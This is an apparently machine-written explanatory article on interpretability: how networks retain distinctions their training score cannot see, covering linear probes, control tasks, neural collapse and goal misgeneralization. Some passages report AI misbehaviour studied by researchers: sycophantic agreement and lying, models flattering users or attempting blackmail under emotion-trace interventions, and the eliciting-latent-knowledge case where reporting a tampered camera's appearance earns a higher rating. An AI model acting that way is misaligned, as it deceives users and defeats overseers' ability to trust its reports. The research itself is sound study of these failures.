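# How neural networks come to represent distinctions their training objective cannot see

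## When a training score cannot tell two things apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve a score, such as the share of photographs the network labels correctly, the points a game-playing program earns, or the rating a person gives a chatbot's answer. These scores are coarse, and two quite different things often earn the same one. Researchers who look inside trained networks sometimes find that a network has lost differences that never affected its score, as one would expect, but they also find that networks keep some differences with no apparent benefit to the score.

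### Networks, objectives and probes

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero, and outputs a new list for the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds one number per possible label. The lists in between are the network's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but each new photograph produces new activations.

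The training objective is the score that training is designed to raise or lower. For a classifier, it is usually a loss to be minimized, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch of examples, often millions of times.

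The loss depends on the activations only through the output, so many different sets of activations would give the same loss. The objective alone does not determine which set a training run will produce. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that the usual loss puts direct pressure on the last layer to sort inputs by label, and that any such sorting in earlier layers is a by-product.

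In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a network that chooses actions) learns from rewards instead of being given correct answers. It observes a state, acts, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the agent's task as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it keeps to its policy.

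In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents walk through small mazes and receive a reward of +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. An agent that starts four moves from the goal and walks straight there receives a total of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the value of its starting position is 0.7, ignoring any discount for delay. From eleven moves away, the total is 0. The goal is a red cross for one agent and a black ring for another, but both receive the same +1 for reaching it.

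To find out what the activations contain, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the network, run it on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, and train a separate linear classifier to predict some property of the input from those activations. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the name, compare probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it. The property can be one that the network was never trained to report. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to name the shape in an image and then fitted probes for its colour and texture.

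A probe can detect a property that training did not put in the network. In Alain and Bengio's small digit-recognition network, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

### Merged, confounded and hidden distinctions

An unscored distinction is a difference that the training score cannot reveal. It can arise in three ways, which call for different remedies.

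A distinction is *merged* when both things appear in training and the objective scores them the same way. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged image classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. Colour is also merged in a shape-naming task where red and blue triangles both count as triangles. In such cases the designers can see the difference and could score it by writing finer labels.

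A distinction is *confounded* when two properties always occur together in training, so the score is the same whichever one the network follows. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a maze agent whose target was always a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line after training. An agent that followed colour and an agent that followed shape would have earned the same reward in every training maze. Unlike in the airplanes and dogs example, the network does have to track something here, but either property will do.

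Hermann and Lampinen built a set of images in which they could vary how closely shape and colour were linked. They drew ten shapes in ten colours, assigned each shape a colour, and set the probability that a shape would appear in its assigned colour. At 0.1, the two properties are unrelated. At 0.5, half of the triangles are red and the rest take some other colour at random. At 0.9, a network that relied on colour alone would still mislabel roughly one image in ten, so training would have errors to reduce. At 1, every triangle is red, and the labels cannot distinguish "triangle" from "red". Confounding is therefore a property of the training data, and examples that break the pattern are enough to remove it, though a few such examples may not change what the network learns.

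If the pattern holds throughout training, the score gives no information about what happens once it breaks. Brown and Young trained each agent to walk towards one goal object at a time, then placed the agent in mazes with two objects, most of them unfamiliar. They observe that behaviour there "is unconstrained by the training objective". An agent may still choose quite consistently between such objects, but the reward alone cannot explain the choice.

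A distinction is *hidden* when it matters to the designers but the evaluator has no access to it. In the standard example, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a camera shows a diamond in a guarded vault, but either the diamond is really there or someone has tampered with the camera. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, describes these as two worlds with identical observations. If a rating depends only on what the camera shows, both worlds must receive the same rating, however attentive the rater is. Finer labels would not help either, because nobody has the information needed to write them. More sensors might help, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that adding them will keep working as systems make more sophisticated plans.

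When a training score does not distinguish two properties, they are usually confounded in the training data. "The diamond is there" and "the diamond appears to be there" have the same answer on every training case that the evaluator judges correctly, so a network gets the same score whichever one it reports. When the evaluator gets a case wrong, reporting the appearance scores higher.

### Equal reward and equal best action

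Two equally rewarded things do not always form an unscored distinction, because an agent may have to treat them differently to get the reward.

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, show this with about the smallest example possible. An agent stands on a line of whole numbers at position s and wants to reach position g. It can move one step left or one step right, and every step costs 1 until it arrives. The best achievable value then depends only on the distance:

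V(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s − g|) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later penalties count for less. A goal one step to the right and a goal one step to the left both have value −1, even though the best actions are opposite.

Suppose the network encodes the goal as the distance |s − g|. The value depends only on this distance, so a value function built on it can be exactly right. But a policy built on it receives the number 1 for both goals, which doesn't determine which way to go. If the two goals are equally common, the policy starts in the wrong direction half the time, however long it trains. Encoding the signed difference s − g instead fixes this, because it is −1 for one goal and +1 for the other.

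Hyeon and colleagues turn this into a general condition. A network's encoding Z of the goal G is *action-sufficient* if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, where S is the state and A is the best action. This means that once the state and the encoding are known, the goal gives no further information about the best action. In the example above, the distance code lacks exactly one bit of that information, the choice between left and right. They prove that any such missing information gives the policy a minimum error that no amount of data or optimisation can reduce. An encoding is *value-sufficient* if the same condition holds for the value instead of the action, and value-sufficiency does not imply action-sufficiency.

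The gap also appears outside the toy case, in simulated cube-manipulation tasks. Hyeon and colleagues gave two policies the same correct subgoals. The first policy used an encoding learned from value prediction, and the second used an encoding learned together with the policy. The first policy succeeded much less often. The value function rose towards the goal along the correct path almost as it should, so bad value estimates do not explain the failure.

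Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result earlier in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* They studied an objective that rewards a representation for revealing which action led from one state to a later one. They constructed two states that call for different actions but that the objective allows a network to *alias*, or encode identically. Requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward as well does not help if the two states carry the same reward.

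Equal reward doesn't prove that the training objective ignores the difference between two things. In a maze, reaching a target down the left corridor and reaching one down the right corridor both earn +1, but an agent that couldn't tell them apart would wander and lose reward. The objective therefore scores the difference through the agent's actions. In reinforcement learning, a distinction is unscored only if ignoring it never reduces the agent's present or later rewards at any point in training. When an agent's activations distinguish two equally rewarded objects, researchers should first check whether the agent needed the difference to find its way.

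The reverse can happen too. With Brown and Young's rewards, a goal two moves to the right is worth 0.9 and a goal ten moves to the right is worth 0.1, but the first move is the same in both cases. A policy could ignore the difference when choosing that move. But many agents have a second output that estimates value, and training that output pushes the network to separate the two cases.

### Late rewards and earlier objectives

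Whether a distinction is unscored also depends on which score is meant, since many networks train on several in turn. Brown and Young list the usual stages for the most capable current AI systems: pre-training on raw data, fine-tuning on example responses, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

For a language model, pre-training mostly means next-word prediction. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Almost any difference in what a text is about will shift those probabilities somewhere. Suppose that people later rate the model's medical answers for politeness alone, so a courteous answer with the right dose gets the same rating as a courteous answer with a dangerous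 one. Distinguishing the doses still helped lower the pre-training loss, because pharmacology texts continue differently after different doses. If the finished model separates the right dose from the wrong one, the politeness ratings did not cause this, and it needs no special explanation.

Comparisons of language models before and after the later stages of training suggest that much carries over in this way. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the internals of pre-trained models and their fine-tuned versions. Both store facts in largely the same places. The "truthfulness direction", a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, is nearly parallel in the two versions, and researchers can use the direction from one to steer the other. The corresponding direction for refusing a request changed.

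*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) attributes a chatbot's tendency to go along with a user's stated opinion to particular attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, seven of the ten relevant heads in the earlier layers and nine of the ten in the later layers were the same before and after post-training (the later stages of training). Post-training barely changed how the model retrieves the answer, but it amplified the components that carry the user's opinion. The model therefore already distinguished the answer from the user's opinion before anyone rated its replies.

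Neither comparison isolates the effect of a reward, since post-training also includes imitation of example responses. Brown and Young's maze experiment isolates this effect better, though its agents are much less like a chatbot. They trained 96 agents on one goal object and then on a second, with reward as the only signal in both stages. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the first goal, including some that the second goal did not share, so the last reward alone does not explain their preferences.

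Anyone who suspects that a network represents a distinction its training score does not measure therefore has several questions to answer. In the agent that learned to walk to yellow lines, do the activations separate colour from shape at all? If they do, did the training reward produce that separation, or did it already exist in the random starting weights or come from some earlier stage? How could someone find it among thousands of activations without knowing where to look? And when the agent meets a yellow gem and a red line, does the separation affect where it goes?

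## What it means for a network to represent a difference

Saying that the agent trained to walk to yellow lines "represents colour" could mean that its activations vary with colour, that a probe can recover colour from them, that colour affects where the agent goes, or that the agent has something like a belief about colour or a goal that involves it. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

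Researchers use the word in most of these ways. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and sorts the senses into states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses.

### Four claims of increasing strength

In the weakest sense, a network represents a property P if the activations H at some layer depend statistically on P across many inputs, meaning that their mutual information I(H; P) is greater than zero. Comparing two inputs is not enough, because almost any two photographs produce slightly different activations. Statistical dependence is still a very weak requirement, and Baker and colleagues point out that by it, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

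A property is decodable if a simple model, usually a linear probe, can recover it from the activations for new inputs. Activations can fully determine a property that a linear probe cannot reliably recover. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property is whether a and b are equal. No straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the best linear probe gets only three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Suppose the next layer computes c = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when a and b are both 1. This adds no information about the input, but a linear probe on a, b and c is always right, because a + b − 2c is 0 when a and b are equal and 1 when they differ.

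A network uses a distinction if changing the distinction's internal trace changes the network's behavior in the expected way. A probe can sometimes decode a distinction that the network does not use. For example, it might perfectly decode a distinction from an activation whose outgoing weights are all zero, but changing that activation would not affect the output. The change in behavior must be the expected one because a large enough disturbance will change the output of almost any network. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) makes this condition exact. Let g(f) be the correct output when the property has the value f. If researchers alter the activations to raise the property by δ, the output should become g(f + δ). A probe is *intervention-faithful* to the extent that the output is close to this value.

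The strongest claim is that the distinction functions in the network as a belief or as part of a goal. A language model may use the fact that "People" is plural to predict "are" as the next word. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) notes that changing this trace from plural to singular should make the model predict "is". That would show that the model uses the trace, but such use hardly amounts to a belief about the world. A belief would combine with other information and affect many different decisions. A goal would determine which outcomes the network's actions tend to bring about. If colour were part of a maze agent's goal, changing the trace of the target colour from yellow to red should send the agent to red objects by whatever route the maze allows, not merely make it turn left.

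The stronger of these claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A network can use a property that no linear probe can read, such as the equality of a and b before anything has computed c. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, makes the same point.

### Networks with random weights

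Alain and Bengio's probe could read digits from random layers, and Hermann and Lampinen could similarly read colour from untrained image networks. A layer with random weights computes many random mixtures of its inputs, and enough of these mixtures together lose little of the information in the inputs.

Researchers check whether training contributed anything by repeating the same measurement on an untrained baseline, which has the same architecture but random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports this comparison for a network that learned from rewards to build molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Training had changed something, since only the trained network could generate high-reward molecules, but this kind of probe was insensitive to the change.

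Another baseline is to fit the probe to the raw input. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), a probe could recover the remainder of a number n after division by 16 from its digits alone, and probing the trained network did no better. The results for the leading digit of T(n), a quantity that depends on several digits of n, do point to learning. This digit became easier to decode from the trained network than from a random one, and decoding continued to improve long after the network had learned to generalise.

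### Probes that compute the property themselves

A probe is also a trained model, and a powerful one may work out the property by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The probe's success is then weak evidence of how the network organises its activations.

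To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks. Their main example uses ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

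A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words.

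Making the probe simpler can widen the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real task barely changed, at 97.2%, while accuracy on the control task fell to 80.6%. But a probe can be too simple. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for the simplest probe, so some of the grammar may be present in a form that the simplest probe cannot detect. Researchers still disagree about whether to prefer the simplest probe or the most powerful one, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts.

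Control tasks can also reveal an effect of training that comparison with an untrained baseline hides. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on random layers placed over the same word vectors. On the control task, however, it scored 65.2% on ELMo's second layer and 75.7% on the random layers. The probe could memorise words more easily from the random layers, so it probably relied more on word identity there and more on grammar in the trained layer.

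Some papers criticise control tasks, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents them as a baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in a control task, which makes the control a poor imitation of language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked the most selective on another test looked the least selective on a control task, where it scored 74.48%. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that follow a simple rule take few bits and memorised labels take many, so the measure reflects how hard the labels are to extract as well as how accurately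 the probe predicts them.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a network learns to name the shapes of toys in photographs, and each toy is either metal or plastic. The labels don't record material, so metal versus plastic is a merged distinction. A researcher photographs 300 toys many times, fits a linear probe for material to some of the photographs, and tests it on 9,000 more photographs of the same toys and one photograph each of 1,000 new toys. Half of the toys are metal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

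The researcher then repeats the measurement with a random material for each toy, and again with the real materials but an untrained network.

| Measurement | Correct on 9,000 photographs of familiar toys | Correct on 1,000 photographs of new toys | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, real materials | 8,910 | 590 | 95.0% |
| Trained network, random materials | 8,910 | 500 | 94.1% |
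| Untrained network, real materials | 8,730 | 570 | 93.0% |

The probe's raw accuracy of 95% is 45 points above chance, but its selectivity is only 0.9 points because it does nearly as well with random materials. It has mostly learned to recognise the 300 toys. The new toys are a better test of material, and on those the probe is right 59% of the time, compared with 57% for the untrained network. With 1,000 photographs, the sampling error on that difference is about 2 points, so the researcher has no good evidence that training added anything.

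The 95% measurement was still correct. It shows that the activations distinguish the toys from one another, and anyone who knows which toy is in the picture can look up its material.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a similar result in language models followed through pre-training. Probes on the untrained models already scored 0.86 to 0.89 on comparisons between numbers. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers had appeared in the probes' training data, so a probe could have learned a value for each number and compared the values itself.

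### Correlated properties

A probe can be accurate, selective and better than an untrained baseline and still track the wrong property. A probe meant to detect truth in a language model's activations must be tested on statements whose truth people have settled, but these also tend to be statements that most people believe and anyone can look up. Herrmann and Levinstein examined a truth probe from Azaria and Mitchell that scored over 80% on common facts. Its data contained statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When they added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probe on some other negated sentences.

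The control is to test the probe on data where the correlated properties are no longer correlated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) does this layer by layer. Its probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked true and false almost exactly backwards, whereas probes that had found nothing would have scored at chance. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. This pattern would be expected if the early probes tracked whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, which adding "not" does not change.

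Each such test rules out only the correlates that researchers have thought to separate. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that its truth probes generalised well to other datasets, but acknowledges that they may still track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than what the model believes.

### Decodable traces that do nothing

A property can also pass all these checks without affecting the output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe on one of these networks identified tense in 82.8% of new sentences, compared with 82.9% for a similar network whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks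 started with, which had been learned under an earlier objective. With random word vectors, the figures fell to about 63% and 64%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ravichander and colleagues showed that tense was useless for the task, but showing whether the networks ignored it requires intervening on their activations. Emneby and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They fitted one probe to minimise prediction error alone and another with a penalty on large weights. The unpenalised probe decoded birth years better, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251. They then replaced the part of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the value from a second person, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match the second person's. For the unpenalised probe, the error after this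 swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. The penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction fitted directly to the results of interventions reduced it to 6.4.

The explanation is in how the probe sets its weights. If v is one of the principal directions in which the activations vary, the weight on it is

w = cov(v, f) / (var(v) + λ/n)

where cov(v, f) is the covariance of the activations along v with the property f, var(v) is their variance along v, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose the network uses a direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, and ignores another with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the ignored direction dominates. If λ/n is 0.01, they become about 0.50 and 0.10.

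Emneby and colleagues measured decoding error on the same people they had used to fit the probes, so some of the unpenalised probe's advantage is probably due to overfitting. Overfitting can't explain all of it, because they found the same split in a small network for which they had every possible input sequence up to a certain length.

Even a probe whose direction influences the output may draw much of its signal from features that have little effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied such a probe, a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, by breaking the model's activations into thousands of features. Only 2 of the 16 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 16 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". In five repeated runs, removing 23 features that ranked high for both alignment and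 effect flipped about 10% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number that ranked high only for alignment and 1% for random features. The gap between 10% and 6% is real but smaller than the headline gap between 27% and 6%, which uses the best result from a range of set sizes.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a state in a language model belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

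- *Accuracy*: the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model should be expected to know.
- *Coherence*: the answers fit together. A model that rates "Paris is in France" as true should rate its negation as false, and rewording a sentence should not change the result.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
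- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the role a belief would have, to decide what to write. If researchers push the trace of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain.

None of these criteria is enough alone. The failure on negations shows why accuracy is insufficient. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should still add up to 1. However, a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be roughly as coherent as one of "this is true". Use is hard to test for beliefs because their effect depends on other factors, such as the model's goal. True beliefs would help both a model trying to inform and one trying to deceive, but the two would write different things.

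An unscored distinction usually meets the accuracy condition, at least on inputs that people can label, because researchers normally notice it through a successful probe. Whether it meets the use condition is generally unproven. The network can score well without using the distinction, so only an intervention can show whether it does. The coherence condition barely applies to colour in a shape classifier, because colour is not a statement that can be negated or combined with others.

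For a hidden distinction, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault, uniformity is the condition most in doubt, because people can check a probe only on cases where they know the answer and must trust it on the rest. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes transferred well between most of the domains it tested, but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model says what the user wants to hear. Training a probe on all the domains together restored good performance, so a shared truth direction seems to exist, but a probe trained on one kind of truth may not find it.

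*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same conditions to another kind of internal state, traces of emotion in language models. It finds the best support for the use condition, because interventions on these traces change how often models flatter users or attempt blackmail. Coherence has partial support, and accuracy has no direct equivalent, since an emotion is not true or false.

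Some researchers define belief without requiring a particular internal trace. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its decisions in settings including kidney disease screening and the bluffing game Werewolf. It finds that a model's stated probabilities measure those beliefs fairly well, especially in the most capable models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its world, which is reflected in how the agent adapts. For example, a weather-reporting system that learns its wind gauge has jammed should stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from its other measurements.

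Goals are harder to attribute than beliefs. An observer can assume that an animal has drives such as feeding and fleeing, and use them to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody knows which drives, if any, to assume for a language model.

### Knowing according to which reader

One objection is that "the model knows X" has no meaning until someone specifies a reader. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a web page on interpretability from Oliver's Notes, says the phrase is shorthand for the claim that X is decodable under a stated readout. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone with the key.

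Information theory partly supports the objection. Processing cannot add information about the world, so if X is the input, I(H; P) ≤ I(X; P) at every layer. The pixels of the vault camera contain at least as much information about the diamond as any activation computed from them. But a network can make that information more accessible to a given decoder. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* treats recoverable information as the amount that the best decoder in a chosen family can extract. For linear decoders, that amount can grow from layer to layer, as it did when c joined a and b.

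One reply is that a network's later layers already use information from its earlier ones, without a researcher choosing how. Testing whether later layers use a pattern is therefore less arbitrary than measuring a probe's accuracy, but the result still depends on which outputs the researcher measures and which inputs they try. Herrmann and Levinstein accept a similar dependence in their own account. They call uniformity a pragmatic condition, because a pattern that appears scattered under a linear probe might appear uniform under a better method. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees in part, arguing that a general account should not make representation depend on a particular task.

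A probe and a model's own answers can disagree widely, as in a case from industrial monitoring. *FactoryBench* (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter language model sensor data from machines and asked whether a fault was present. A linear probe on the model's activations was right 83% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model knew about the faults but failed to report them, because a probe on an untrained copy of the network scored 84% and simple statistics of the raw signal scored 83%.

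## Why unscored distinctions survive training

In the industrial monitoring case, the random weights passed along information about faults, and training left it in place. Gradient descent only pushes activations in directions that lower the loss, so if two inputs already get the right outputs, nothing in the loss pushes their activations together.

An unscored distinction can survive training for four reasons. The random starting weights may leave a trace of it that no gradient removes. The network may build separate detectors for dissimilar inputs that share a label. An agent may need the distinction to choose its actions, even though both outcomes give the same reward. Finally, an earlier or additional objective may have scored it.

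### Traces of the random starting weights

A network with two hidden activations is enough to show how a random trace survives. Its input describes an object by its shape s, which is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a square, and its colour c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Shape and colour vary independently. The hidden layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, which gives the hidden state

h = s·u + c·v

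where u and v are the columns of W for shape and colour. The output is a·h, or 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. These output weights, a = (0.6, 0.8), stay fixed, and training changes only W. The correct output is s, so colour is irrelevant to the task.

Because shape and colour are independent, the average squared error is

(a·u − 1)² + (a·v)²

The gradient with respect to v is 2(a·v)a, so training can move v only along a. Suppose v starts at (1, 0), so a·v is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step cuts a·v by a fifth, to 0.48, then 0.384, and eventually almost to zero. By then training has subtracted about 0.6a, or (0.36, 0.48), from v, leaving about (0.64, −0.48).

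A red triangle and a blue triangle now get the same output, because 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0. Their hidden states still differ by 2v, which has length 1.6, down from 2 before training. More training would not bring them closer, because the gradient is zero.

A linear probe could recover colour from these hidden states without error, but the network does not use colour, since shifting the states along (0.64, −0.48) would not change the output. The colours were slightly further apart in the untrained network, so training did not create the separation.

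In a larger layer, training would remove even less of the trace. If v has 1,000 random entries, its component along a makes up about a thousandth of its squared length on average, and removing that component brings the two colours only about 0.05% closer together. Real training also changes the output weights, which can let the gradient act on more of the trace. Many training runs also include weight decay, which erodes the trace by shrinking all the weights. Smaller starting weights would also leave a smaller trace. If v had started at (0.01, 0), the hidden states would have ended only 0.016 apart.

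Some random weights never change during training. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) describes neurons whose weighted sum is negative for every training input. The network replaces negative sums with zero, so such a neuron outputs zero for all of these inputs and receives no gradient. It can't distinguish between training inputs, but an unfamiliar input might activate it, and its random weights would then affect the output.

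### Separate detectors and neural collapse

Airplanes and dogs have few visual features in common. If they share a label, a network may lower its loss most easily by learning one detector for wings and another for fur, both of which raise that label's score. Suppose the detectors give (1, 0) for an airplane and (0, 1) for a dog, and the output adds the two values. Both images get an output of 1, but their hidden states are about 1.4 apart. Training created these detectors, so here the hidden states of an untrained network should separate airplanes from dogs less well than those of the trained one.

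*Neural collapse*, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, seems to rule out the survival of unscored distinctions. It appears when training continues after a classifier already labels every training example correctly. In the last layer before the output, the activations for each label draw together around their mean. The means of different labels end up equally far apart and as widely separated as possible, so the means of three labels would form an equilateral triangle. The output weights for each label line up with its mean. If airplanes and dogs shared a label and all their activations ended up at exactly the same point, no probe could separate them.

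But the activations only approach that point. The usual measure of this part of neural collapse is

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where C is the number of labels, Σ_W describes how examples spread around their own label's mean, and Σ_B describes how the means spread around the overall mean. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which here plays the part of division. NC₁ therefore measures the spread within labels relative to the spread between them. Suppose two labels have means 1 apart, airplanes and dogs sit 0.01 apart within one of them, and images of each kind scatter by only 0.001. The variance within that label is then about 0.01% of the variance between labels, which looks like collapse, yet a linear probe could separate airplanes from dogs almost perfectly.

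Much of the theory of neural collapse could not reveal such a difference. As Yang and colleagues point out, it treats the last-layer activations as free variables that training can set to any value. The calculation leaves out the images, so only the labels can affect the result.

### Ten classes recovered from five labels

Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether the images matter. They paired the classes by their numbers in the dataset, not by meaning: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training images. NC₁ fell towards zero, so neural collapse occurred.

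Researchers trained a network on images from ten classes merged in pairs under five labels, then measured the average squared distance between the last-layer activations of every pair of original classes. Airplanes were much closer to dogs, which shared their label, than to any class with a different label, as neural collapse predicts, but they were closer still to other airplanes. The ten classes also formed separate groups earlier in training than the five labels did. The two classes under each label were still distinguishable after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training images.

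Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. They compressed the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the images under each merged label into two groups. A linear probe fitted to predict these ten groups put over 93% of new photographs in the right original class, about the same accuracy as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

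Yang and colleagues helped the algorithm by telling it how many classes to look for. Because the groups it found had no names, they also tried every way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best. Even so, a network that had kept only the merged labels would have scored about 50%, since it could separate the two classes in each pair only by chance. Random weights probably don't explain the result either, because if they separated the classes this well, training on all ten labels would hardly improve accuracy.

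Merged classes separated less well when they were similar, as the explanation based on separate detectors predicts. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, officially grouped into 20 categories of five similar classes each. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on those 20 categories, bicycles remained mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stood apart from the two-wheeled vehicles. The classes separated much better when Yang and colleagues grouped them at random instead.

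The effect also depended on the network's design and training settings. ResNet and DenseNet kept the original classes of CIFAR-10 apart, but VGG did not.

Yang and colleagues prove a version of the result for a much simpler case. Their data come from four clusters, each with Gaussian noise around its mean, and the four means are perpendicular to one another. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label −1. The network has one hidden layer, and its output weights are all fixed at 1. After a certain number of training steps, with high probability, the hidden states of two examples from cluster 1 are much closer together than those of one example from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2.

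The proof depends on how each neuron's weights grow. Early in training, ignoring the noise, a neuron's weights move towards a cluster's mean at a rate proportional to the square of the neuron's current response to that mean. A neuron whose random initial weights respond twice as strongly to cluster 1 as to cluster 2 therefore moves towards cluster 1 four times as fast as towards cluster 2. Because the initial weights vary, different neurons specialise in different clusters, even though the label doesn't distinguish those clusters.

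The theorem holds only for certain combinations of sizes. Yang and colleagues give one set of values that, in a million dimensions, works out to cluster means of length about 1,300, noise of length about 1,000, 83 training examples and 14 neurons. The number of training steps is also fixed, so the theorem does not show that the clusters stay apart if training continues indefinitely.

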